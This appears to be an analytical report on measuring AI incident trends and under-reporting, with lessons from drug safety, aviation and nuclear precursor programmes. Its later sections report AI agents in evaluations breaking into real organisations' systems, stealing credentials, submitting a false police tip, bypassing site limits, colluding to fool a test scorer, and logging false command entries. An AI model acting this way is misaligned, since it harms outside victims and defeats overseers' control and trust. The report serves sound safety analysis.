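PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)].

Deleted data accounts for 10% of the reports about Agent A and 2% of those about other agents, so the PRR is 5. Under a common rule, regulators treat a result as a signal if there are at least three reports of the problem, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table differs from what we would expect if both rows had the same mix of reports. Here it is over 40, so the result for Agent A counts as a signal.

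Exposure doesn't affect the percentage. If three times as many people used Agent A, it would have about 60 reports of deleted data out of 600, which is still 10%. General publicity doesn't affect the percentage either, provided it makes users equally likely to report every kind of problem. But publicity about one particular problem can change it, as the next table shows. In each row, Agent A is just as likely to delete data as before.

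| What changes | Agent A: deletions / all reports | Other agents: deletions / all reports | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 / 200 | 40 / 2,000 | 5.0 |
| Use of Agent A triples | 60 / 600 | 40 / 2,000 | 5.0 |
| A news story triples reports of Agent A's deletions | 60 / 240 | 40 / 2,000 | 12.5 |
| Agent A starts leaking passwords, which adds 800 reports | 20 / 1,000 | 40 / 2,000 | 1.0 |
| A scandal adds 200 reports of deletions by a rival | 20 / 200 | 240 / 2,200 | 0.9 |

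A news story can inflate a signal, and a large number of other reports can hide one. The password leak is the most worrying case, because Agent A has become more dangerous and its signal for deleted data has disappeared. An analyst can guard against this by recalculating the ratio without the reports that dominate the table, or by using only reports from before the publicity began.

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) has other faults that are harder to correct. An agent that is twice as likely as its rivals to cause every kind of harm will have the same mix of reports as they do, so its PRR for each harm will be 1. The ratio also can't show that all agents are becoming more dangerous together. A regulator who checks thousands of product-problem pairs will find some that cross the thresholds by chance, so a signal is only a reason to investigate.

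The AIID would be a poor basis for such ratios because its few hundred incidents a year are spread over so many products and harms that most cells of the table would be empty or nearly empty. The adverse event system that Gailmard and colleagues propose could collect enough reports to calculate the ratios, but officials would have to sort the reports into consistent categories.

Reports of deepfakes may already be obscuring other kinds of incident in the AIID. According to MIT, the share of incidents that involve fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of incidents. The share that MIT attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has been falling. This may be because AI products have become more reliable, or because reports of deepfakes have crowded out reports of product failures.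 Simon Mylius, who works on MIT's tracker, told TIME that trends are very hard to see when a database lumps such different technologies together.

### When a count is enough

A rise in a raw count can support a warning when neither how much the AI is used nor how its failures are recorded could have changed enough to explain the rise. A tenfold jump in refused delete commands the day after a model update would qualify, if the number of sessions was about normal. A tenfold rise in press reports over two years would be much weaker evidence, because both use and press coverage could have grown a lot in that time.

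Counting only severe incidents may better show whether danger is rising, since journalists are less likely to overlook a death than a wrong answer. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* would make this possible because it rates AIID incidents on a five-level scale for each of 13 types of harm. However, MIT advises treating any trends as indicative until further analysis confirms them.

The total also matters to anyone who has to deal with the consequences. A crisis helpline needs to know that there may have been 4 million harmful conversations in a year, even if each conversation was safer than before. A growing count is a reason for the helpline to prepare, as long as it reflects a real increase in cases rather than more thorough recording.

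Judging whether a product is becoming more dangerous requires a ratio. Harm per exposure is the better choice when use can be estimated, as with chatbots and self-driving cars, because it can reveal a change that affects every product. Without an estimate of use, the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) can still identify a product with an unusual problem.

For some harms neither method works. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-assisted cyberattacks were causing more data breaches at large financial companies. Verizon, which publishes a yearly report on breaches, recorded 117 at large financial organisations in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. Breaches at financial organisations of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300. The organisation's size was unknown in most cases, so the apparent fall among large ones may be noise. None of the sources separated attacks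 that used AI from those that didn't.

Exposure, in this case the number of attempted attacks, was even harder to estimate, because attackers don't announce their attempts and a bank that repels one usually deals with it privately. A PRR would not help, because it needs reports that identify the AI product, and victims rarely know which product an attacker used. Mengesha and colleagues therefore left the question unclassified. They suggest that the authorities to whom banks must report breaches may already have enough data to answer it.

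They reached the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. There is no matching figure for 2024 because the FBI's 2025 report was the first with a section on AI. Many victims may not have realised that a video was fake. Older surveys also suggest that only about 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official body.

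Nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting the scams, but they consider the evidence too weak to classify the trend. A second year of FBI figures on AI would at least let researchers compare complaints between years, but more victims might mention AI simply because they had heard of deepfakes.

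## Who reports, who stays silent, and how much is missing

Most victims of mass-market fraud never complain to an official body, so most frauds can't reach a database that relies on complaints. Other AI failures go missing for other reasons. Six filters stand between a harm and its entry in a record, and a failure has to get through all of them:

- *Detection*: somebody notices that something went wrong.
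- *Attribution*: they realise that an AI system contributed to it.
- *Recording*: they write it down or keep the logs.
- *Disclosure*: somebody who knows about it tells an outsider.
- *Capture*: a database's editors or software find the account.
- *Scope*: the event fits the database's rules on what to include.

Modest losses at each filter multiply into a large one. If each filter lets 80% of failures through, the share that reaches the record is

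0.8^6 ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

If each filter lets through 90% of incidents, 53% pass all six, and if each lets through 70%, 12% do. The first five filters determine how complete a record is within its scope, and the sixth determines how much harm it deliberately excludes.

The percentages in this table are invented, and each applies only to the failures that got through the filters above it. In reality, the share of failures lost differs from filter to filter.

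| Filter | Driverless car injures a pedestrian | Agent deletes a customer database | Software wrongly rejects a job applicant | Server refuses an agent's delete command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| Attribution | 95% | 90% | 30% | 90% |
| Recording | 100% | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Disclosure | 95% | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| Capture | 90% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Scope | 100% | 95% | 90% | 50% |
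| **Share that reaches the record** | **81%** | **10%** | **0.04%** | **0.06%** |

If each of these events happened 1,000 times, the record would include about 812 of the pedestrian injuries, 97 of the database deletions, and probably none of the rejected applicants or refused commands. A reader could easily conclude that cars were the main problem, even though the events were equally common.

Improving a step that nearly all incidents already get through barely raises the share that is recorded. For deleted databases, perfect detection would raise that share from 9.7% to 10.3%, while doubling the disclosure rate would raise it to 19%. For rejected applicants, the biggest gap is in detection, because hardly any of them know there is something to report.

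Harms reach the databases easily when they are sudden, happen in public, and have a victim who knows which product to blame. They tend to go unrecorded when they build up slowly or when the victim never sees the decision that caused them. Near misses are mostly missing because no one discloses them.

### Failures that nobody had noticed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its past cybersecurity tests for anything similar. The search, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the following day. Across six runs, the earliest of them from April, Claude models had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were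 in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

None of the three organisations had noticed. One was a security company that routinely installs new software packages to check them for malware. Claude had published a malicious package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including the security company's scanner, which Claude used to steal the company's credentials.

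Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. In August, while compiling material for METR's investigation of the incidents, its staff found a batch of transcripts that the search had missed. According to SecurityWeek, this batch contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The figures in the title of The Next Web's article, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, work out to about 120 million transcripts for each case.

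In October Anthropic disclosed another set of cases, which it considers much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits on a tool for fetching web pages

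One of the forms Claude submitted was a false tip about an unsolved murder. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of these pages belonged to the Philadelphia police. Claude wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed to have seen someone matching the description, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

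Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports the dates the police published. Claude sent the false tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip, so reporting it immediately would have shortened the 81-day delay by only nine days. The tip was in the police's own records the whole time, but the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

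*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since stopped giving its models live web access in internal evaluations.

These cases became public between July and October, although the events go back to January. A plot by disclosure date would show a sudden rise in the summer, much of it due to one company starting to search for cases after another had been caught. A developer that never searched its old transcripts would have no cases to report.

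### What each party stands to lose

A developer that finds a failure in its logs has to decide whether to tell anyone. Let *R* be the cost of reporting it, in lawsuits, bad press and staff time. Let *S* be the cost if the company hides the failure and it comes out anyway, and *q* the probability that it does. On money alone, reporting is the cheaper course when

*R* < *q* × *S*.

If reporting a failure costs a company $2 million and being caught concealing it costs $20 million, reporting saves money only if the chance of exposure is above 10%. That chance may be close to zero when the failure happened entirely on the company's own computers. Companies also report because their staff think it right or because the law requires it.

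Events in 2026 probably raised both *R* and *q*. California's lawsuit quotes OpenAI's own count of its losses of control, which gives lawyers at every other developer a reason to advise against counting. But outside researchers reconstructed posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki, so a company can no longer assume that such traces will stay hidden.

Rivalry between developers can either discourage or encourage disclosure. No developer wants to be the only one with an embarrassing failure, and if each waits for another to go first, none of them reports. Once OpenAI had disclosed its break-in, disclosure became less embarrassing for the others. Anthropic published nine days later and listed several ways its own incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw. It also praised OpenAI for publishing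 and urged other laboratories to search their records.

A business that uses an AI system has reason to keep quiet about failures, because publicity could lose it customers and perhaps jeopardize an insurance claim. It has more reason to speak out if it can blame a supplier. If an agent deletes a database because of the cloud provider's design, the owner can complain publicly and hope for compensation, but an owner who had left the administrator's password in a file will probably say less. Open catalogues may therefore overrepresent failures that seem to be the supplier's fault.

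Fear of losing a job is only one reason an engineer might not report a failure. Changing an agent's permissions may take ten minutes, while writing a clear account for strangers could take an afternoon and would benefit people the engineer will never meet. The engineer also may not know where to send the account. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a call by the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national US database to which companies could report.

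Victims don't always want publicity either. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October cases partly at their request. A hospital or bank that admits an agent got in through a basic flaw invites other attackers to try the same thing. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, issued their own statement, perhaps because they have to answer to the families of murder victims. Individual victims may feel ashamed of having believed a fake video, or may accept a settlement that forbids them to talk.

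Journalists need a story that is new and that they can check. They cover the first AI agent to wipe a company's database but not the fiftieth, even if the fiftieth does more damage. A named victim with screenshots is also much easier to write about than a statistical pattern in loan decisions.

Regulators usually run the database, but they can also have a stake in how many reports it contains. If reports double in a year, legislators may ask what the regulator has been doing, and an official who wants to avoid that question can set the reporting threshold high or interpret it narrowly. An agency seeking a larger budget has the opposite incentive. Penalties can also discourage reporting. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports easier to file and setting strict rules on conflicts of interest.

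### How complete other industries' records are

Nobody has measured how complete an AI incident database is by comparing it with a full count of AI harms. Other industries have made this comparison for their own records, and their results vary widely.

Collisions between wildlife and airliners in the United States are at the high end of reporting rates. Wei and Heim cite an estimate by biologist Richard Dolbeer that the FAA's reporting systems receive reports of 91% of these collisions. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that someone else had also submitted.

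Harmful drug reactions are among the events least often reported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006. The studies used closer surveillance to find reactions, then checked how many doctors had reported. The median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. In general practice, doctors reported serious reactions more often, but the median share unreported was still 80%. In hospitals, serious reactions went unreported about as often as other reactions.

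Bird strikes are easier to notice and report than drug side effects, which fits the difference in their reporting rates. A bird that hits an airliner often leaves a dent or stain on the plane, or a carcass on the runway. Pilots, mechanics and airport staff can each notice these signs, and people are rarely blamed for the strike. A patient who feels dizzy after taking a new pill may be dizzy because of the illness, so the doctor has to suspect the drug and then find time to fill in a form.

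A deleted database is like a bird strike in that the owner notices at once and usually knows what caused it, but it is less likely to be disclosed because somebody will look careless. A chatbot that slowly deepens a user's delusions is more like a drug reaction, because the user's family may blame an existing illness. If AI databases capture such harms no better than doctors report drug reactions, they contain about one in 17 of them, though this estimate is based on the analogy rather than on measurement.

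### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must tell investors about important risks and events in filings that carry legal liability. These filings can be used to test one part of the disclosure filter. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) looked for 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID), dated 2019 to 2026, in the filings of the companies involved.

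Chincholikar and Chawla excluded most incidents before they searched company filings. In 398 cases, the AIID named only individuals or generic actors, such as unknown scammers. In another 400, they could not identify the organisation with enough confidence, and 243 involved private companies. After removing foreign and delisted companies, they had 307 incidents involving 21 companies, with Alphabet and Meta accounting for more than half of the incidents. For each incident, they then searched the company's annual, quarterly and special-event filings from the following 12 months.

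| Most specific thing in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A legal consequence, such as a lawsuit, without a clear account of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| A general warning about both the technology and the type of harm | 84 | 27.4% |
| A general warning about only one of them | 194 | 63.2% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The incidents that companies disclosed mostly involved large sums of money or formal legal action. Zillow, a property company whose pricing software led it to overpay for houses, reported an effect of about $304 million. General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless-car business, Cruise. Severity seemed to matter much less, though the numbers are very small. Companies specifically disclosed two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones. The study could have reliably detected a difference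 only if the rate for severe incidents had reached about 13%.

To check their keyword search, Chincholikar and Chawla read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents and found no missed disclosures. Only 20 of those 40 came from the 278 incidents with general warnings, so the search could still have missed disclosures for as many as 14% of that group. Even then, about 85% of all the incidents would have gone unmentioned.

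All 307 incidents were already public, and the law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. Chincholikar and Chawla didn't search press releases, blogs or calls with investors. Their result therefore doesn't show that companies concealed 300 incidents, but it does show that a duty designed to protect investors produces almost no record of harm to anyone else.

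*Whose Risks Count?* adds incidents from two other databases and asks whether the company had ever warned investors about that type of risk. For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company had given no such warning, either before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. Companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. A company loses money when its product fails, but it may lose none when its search engine deprives independent newspapers of readers. Both studies draw on the AIID, so their agreement that companies rarely mention incidents is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate samples would be.

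### Do reporting laws reduce harm?

Data breach laws offer the best evidence on what compulsory reporting achieves. Between 2003 and 2018, all 50 US states passed laws requiring organisations to tell people when their data was stolen, but the provisions varied by state. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used those differences to find out which provisions reduced identity theft.

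Kesari applied a method called *synthetic control* to complaints made nationwide to the Federal Trade Commission since 2000. The method compares a state that adopts a provision with a mix of states that have not, weighted to match the adopting state's earlier record. If reports of identity theft then fall in the adopting state but not in the mix, the gap is the estimated effect.

| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
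|---|---|
| Organisations must also notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| The duty also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| The basic duty to notify the people affected, or a right to sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Organisations must notify people even when they judge the risk to be low | About 5% more |

Requiring companies to tell a regulator about a data breach had at least twice the effect of the basic duty to tell the people affected. A person who receives a letter about stolen data can change a password or freeze an account, but a regulator can investigate the company and recover money for its customers. A similar duty for AI would probably do more good if reports went to an office with the staff and powers to act on them.

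The 5% increase is harder to interpret. Kesari considers laws that force disclosure of low-risk breaches counterproductive. People who get many harmless warnings might start to ignore the serious ones. But the study measures complaints, and a theft leads to a complaint only if the victim notices it and reports it. A letter about a minor breach may prompt someone to check their bank account, find an unrelated fraud and report it. In that case, part of the increase would come from better detection. By the same reasoning, the other provisions may have reduced identity theft by more than they reduced complaints.

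Organisations that are required to report a data breach often don't say how it happened. According to Government Technology, the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, counted a record 3,322 data compromises in 2025, and 70% of the notices didn't explain how the breach had happened. The centre says this is partly because state laws are uneven and recent legal interpretations allow less detail. If an AI agent had carried out one of these unexplained breaches, the breach would have been disclosed, but readers of the notice couldn't have attributed it to AI.

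### Estimating what is missing from two lists

A method called *capture-recapture* can estimate how many events are missing from two incomplete lists. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch a second batch. The smaller the share of marked fish in the second batch, the higher the estimate.

Suppose one database lists 60 cases in which agents deleted customer data last year, another lists 50, and 20 cases appear in both. The second database caught 20 of the first one's 60 cases, or one in three. If it also caught one in three of all cases, its 50 entries imply a total of 150. In symbols, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the lengths of the lists and *m* for the number of cases in common,

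*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150.

Together the lists contain 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different cases, so 60 of the estimated 150 are missing from both. The first list is 40% complete, the second 33%, and the two combined 60%. The estimate is rough because only 20 cases appear on both lists, and the usual 95% range for the total is about 110 to 185.

The calculation assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. AI databases don't meet this assumption because the AIID and the OECD's monitor, AIM, both rely on news reports, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. A deletion that no journalist covered will be missing from both. The 150 therefore estimates how many cases reached the news. If only one in five did, the true total is 750, and the number missing from both lists is 660 instead of 60.

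Differences in fame have the same effect even among cases that reach the news. Both lists will probably include a deletion at a famous company and miss one at a small company. This makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. An analyst can reduce the problem by estimating well-known and obscure companies separately, if each group has enough cases.

Missed matches raise the estimate. If five of the 20 shared cases go unrecognised because the databases describe them too differently, *m* falls to 15 and the estimate rises to 200. The AIM is prone to this because it can file an accident and the later lawsuit as separate events, so an analyst has to check the matches by hand before trusting the total.

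Researchers who combine databases usually remove the duplicates that this method needs, though they could report the number of shared cases in one extra line. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the AIM, 141 from a catalogue called AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. These totals suggest that the databases differ greatly in how many such incidents they capture, but the split also depends on which record the researchers kept when two databases had the same case, since each incident appears only once in the final collection.

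A better pair of lists would come from people who learn about failures in different ways. For deleted data, one list could be the recovery requests that customers send to a cloud provider, and the other could be posts on X. The two are not fully independent, because an angry customer may both contact the provider and post. But the recovery requests would include customers who never post and whom news-based databases miss, so the estimate would probably be more accurate.

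### Why better reporting can look like worse safety

Better monitoring can make a company look more dangerous because it uncovers more failures to report. For example, a developer's agents might cause 100 failures in one year, of which it finds and reports 20. If it fixes the worst faults and improves its monitoring the next year, while a careless rival does neither, it could report more failures than the rival even though its agents cause fewer.

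| | Actual failures | Share found and reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, first year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Developer, second year | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Rival, second year | 100 | 5% | 5 |

Suppose a developer halves its failures but finds and reports a larger share of them, so its reports rise by half. It now has six times as many reports as a rival that is twice as dangerous. If customers, journalists or legislators judge the two by their number of reports, the developer's managers will learn to look less hard for failures.

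The Institute for Law & AI's proposed duty to detect incidents would help, as long as it penalized failing to look or hiding the results, not reporting many incidents. Anthropic needed only a day to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April, so such a duty would probably uncover more than shortening the reporting deadline again. Engineers also need protection from punishment and a short form they can send to someone who will act on it.

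Telling victims also helps, because it gives people outside the company the facts. Ghaffary reports that Trump administration officials said in October they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents. A company that has told its victims can no longer count on the incident staying secret, which raises *q* if it tries to hide the rest. The rule can't help with failures the company has missed.

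Other figures can help distinguish better reporting from greater danger. If a company is only getting better at finding failures, the delay between event and discovery should shrink, the share of minor cases should grow, and its own staff should find more of the failures before outsiders do. A bare count such as "three incidents" can't be compared with the next review without the size of the search, which gives a rate such as six runs out of 141,006, or about four in 100,000.

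## Can past failures forecast worse ones?

A rate such as six runs in 141,006 describes what has already gone wrong. Many people who keep incident records also hope that minor failures will show where a disaster is likely, early enough to prevent it.

### Heinrich's triangle

The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer who studied workplace accidents in the 1930s. After analysing about 50,000 incidents, he concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Hospital reports follow a similar pattern. In one study, 82% of reported incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm.

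Such triangles are easy to find, because mild events are nearly always more common than severe ones. They help with forecasting only if the ratio of mild to severe accidents stays steady and both kinds have the same causes. In that case, a factory that halved its minor injuries would also halve its deaths. But between 1993 and 2007, the rate of non-fatal injuries at work in the United States fell by 51%, while the rate of deaths fell by only 24%.

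Krause (2010), in *New Findings on Serious Injury and Fatality Prevention*, used data from six companies to explain why serious injuries don't fall along with lesser ones. Serious injuries often had different causes, and about 80% of the lesser injuries had little potential to be serious. A warehouse might record hundreds of cut fingers a year, while the main risk of death comes from its forklifts. Gloves would lower the injury count without making the forklifts any safer. Similarly, an AI company could halve its recorded errors by fixing wrong dates in meeting summaries, while its agents remained just as likely to delete a database.

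Other research is divided on whether mild and severe accidents have the same causes. Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* cites one study that found different causes and another that found the same ones. It also cites a healthcare study that found no fixed ratio between mild and severe accidents. Nobody can check Heinrich's own figures, because his original data are no longer available.

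Yorio and Moore tested whether accidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next, using records from more than 25,000 US mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines with more accidents were more likely to have a death the following year. Serious injuries were better predictors than slight ones, although this second result depended on how severity was graded. A mine's minor accidents therefore give some indication of how dangerous it is, but preventing them wouldn't necessarily prevent deaths, since bad management could cause both.

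### Scoring near misses at nuclear plants

If only a fifth of minor events could have been serious, analysts need a way to identify them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) looks for *precursors*, lesser events that share part of the causal chain of a serious accident, in this case severe damage to a reactor's core. For each event a plant reports, analysts match what failed to the accident sequences in a computer model of the plant, then calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million.

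Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start one time in 20, and a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without them but fails one time in 50. These figures are invented. The core is in danger only if all three fail, so the probability is

1/20 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/20,000.

If one generator was already broken when the storm hit, the probability is 1/20 × 1/50, or one in 1,000. In both cases the power comes back and nobody is hurt, but the second event is 20 times as dangerous. The multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the same mechanic had botched the same repair on both generators, one in 20,000 would be far too low an estimate.

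The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* gives the results for 63,005 events and conditions between 1969 and 2005.

| Probability of core damage | Events above this level |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 262 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 237 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 166 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| 1 in 100 | 5 |
| 1 in 10 | 3 |

Earthquake numbers fall by a factor of about ten with each step in magnitude. The number of these events falls unevenly with severity, by a factor of 1.1 at one step and more than six at another. An engineer therefore can't estimate the number of severe events from the number of mild ones, and has to score each event instead.

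Adding up the scores gives the number of accidents that the events imply. Five events with a one in 100 chance of core damage imply

5 × 0.01 = 0.05 accidents.

If the five events happened over ten years, plants that kept operating the same way could expect about one accident every 200 years. There would probably be no accidents in those ten years, and the engineers could learn very little from that count alone. The estimate depends on accurate scores, though. If the true chance was one in 20 each time, the expected number of accidents over the ten years would be 0.25, or one every 40 years.

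Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, shows that this method discards most of the record. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. Analysts set aside 141 at the first screening and found that nine of the other 24 were precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor, which no plant had reported at the time. Over the decade to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk, but a chart of precursors per year would give all 74 the same weight.

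Regulators can also use the scores to set a simple warning threshold. At one time the NRC aimed for no more than one "significant" precursor a year, meaning an event with at least a one in 1,000 chance of core damage. According to a later NRC report, the last such event was in 2002, when inspectors found several faults at once at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The same plant had a much more famous precursor 25 years earlier.

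### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A misleading gauge reading made the operators think the reactor had plenty of water, so they turned off the emergency pumps. After about 20 minutes they realised what was happening and closed a second valve on the same line. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed.

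Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw that the same mistake at full power could be disastrous. In memos over the following months, they recommended telling operators at all the company's plants not to turn off the pumps in that situation. The company still hadn't sent the instruction on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. This reactor, also a Babcock & Wilcox design, was running at nearly full power. The operators cut back the pumps, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

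In September 1978, a year after Davis-Besse, an expert review recommended studying precursors. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the NRC set up its programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after Three Mile Island. An earlier start might have drawn attention to the valve, but the engineers had already understood the danger. The missing step was simply to pass their advice on to the operators.

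### The break-in at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also followed a series of milder failures. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. One of them, an unreleased research model, did most of what followed. OpenAI brought in METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

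Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board. METR concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it, and less to steal answers. The effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get around.

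OpenAI had at least three chances to notice before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.

| When | What staff or monitors saw | What OpenAI did | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | A team observed it, but its importance was not clear to the leaders who handled the July outage | About 6 weeks |
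| 27 June | A security alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board to move through the network | Staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 days |
| 5 July | An outage, after which staff found that someone had taken control of an internal software service | Rebuilt the service, closed the known gaps and resumed testing on 7 July | 6 days |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Much as at Davis-Besse, one group had seen the warning, and another group, who didn't know what it meant, made the decision. OpenAI's repair in July also dealt with the route the agents had used but did not change their behaviour. The agents had a new message board within two days of the restart.

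Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests, and on 20 July the company linked its agents to the attack. The attack had ended a week earlier, a shorter gap than the "several weeks" in Wheatley's account.

### Earlier escapes and earlier warnings

AI agents had been escaping tests for years. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026), the head of the security company Horizon3.ai says that in 2019 a prototype agent on a founder's home network logged into a device using the device's default password, and a badly configured firewall then let it scan other people's systems. At another security firm, an agent in a basic hacking exercise tried to break out of the machine hosting the exercise because the answer might be on the system behind it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME, an agent from a laboratory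 associated with the Chinese company Alibaba, mined cryptocurrency without permission. ROME's developers described it in a December 2025 paper.

A reader of these cases could have expected another escape, but its scale would have been harder to foresee. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases, most of them from METR's own tests and Anthropic's published model reports. Until spring 2026, the typical documented case involved a single agent that edited the tests it was supposed to pass or looked up the answers. In July, hundreds of agents divided up the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, where an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The ones METR found were small trials, and more extensive ones would have been harder to spot.

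The cases that came to light over the summer also differed in their causes. Scientific American quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who objects to grouping them together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and the UK's AI Security Institute had given its agents access on purpose. Martin says nobody was monitoring the agents in any of the cases. An analyst who scored the cases as precursors would therefore record failures of different safeguards, along with the lack of monitoring common to all of them.

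Some researchers had given a fairly specific warning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly could on a small scale but could not yet make the deployment hard to shut down, and expected this to change substantially within months. Fortune (2026) reports that other researchers had warned of such incidents for years, and that people often dismissed their warnings as alarmist.

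METR's forecast holds up well. The July agents were running with OpenAI's permission, but they acted together for days without its knowledge. METR had reached its view by testing current models, asking how companies monitored them, and collecting past cases, rather than by extrapolating from a count. The older and vaguer warnings are harder to credit. Anyone who had treated the 2019 escape as a sign of imminent disaster would have raised false alarms for seven years.

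### What the break-in may foretell

Minor and major failures had a common cause in this case. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that attempts to probe and exploit the surrounding systems had become more frequent during one training run. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. In some cases, training had rewarded the agent for succeeding this way. A developer that saw the same rise while training another model would have good reason to expect trouble from that model.

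In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. One of METR's investigators thinks that within about six months of the August report, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. The investigator also doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because the July agents were trying to fool a scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

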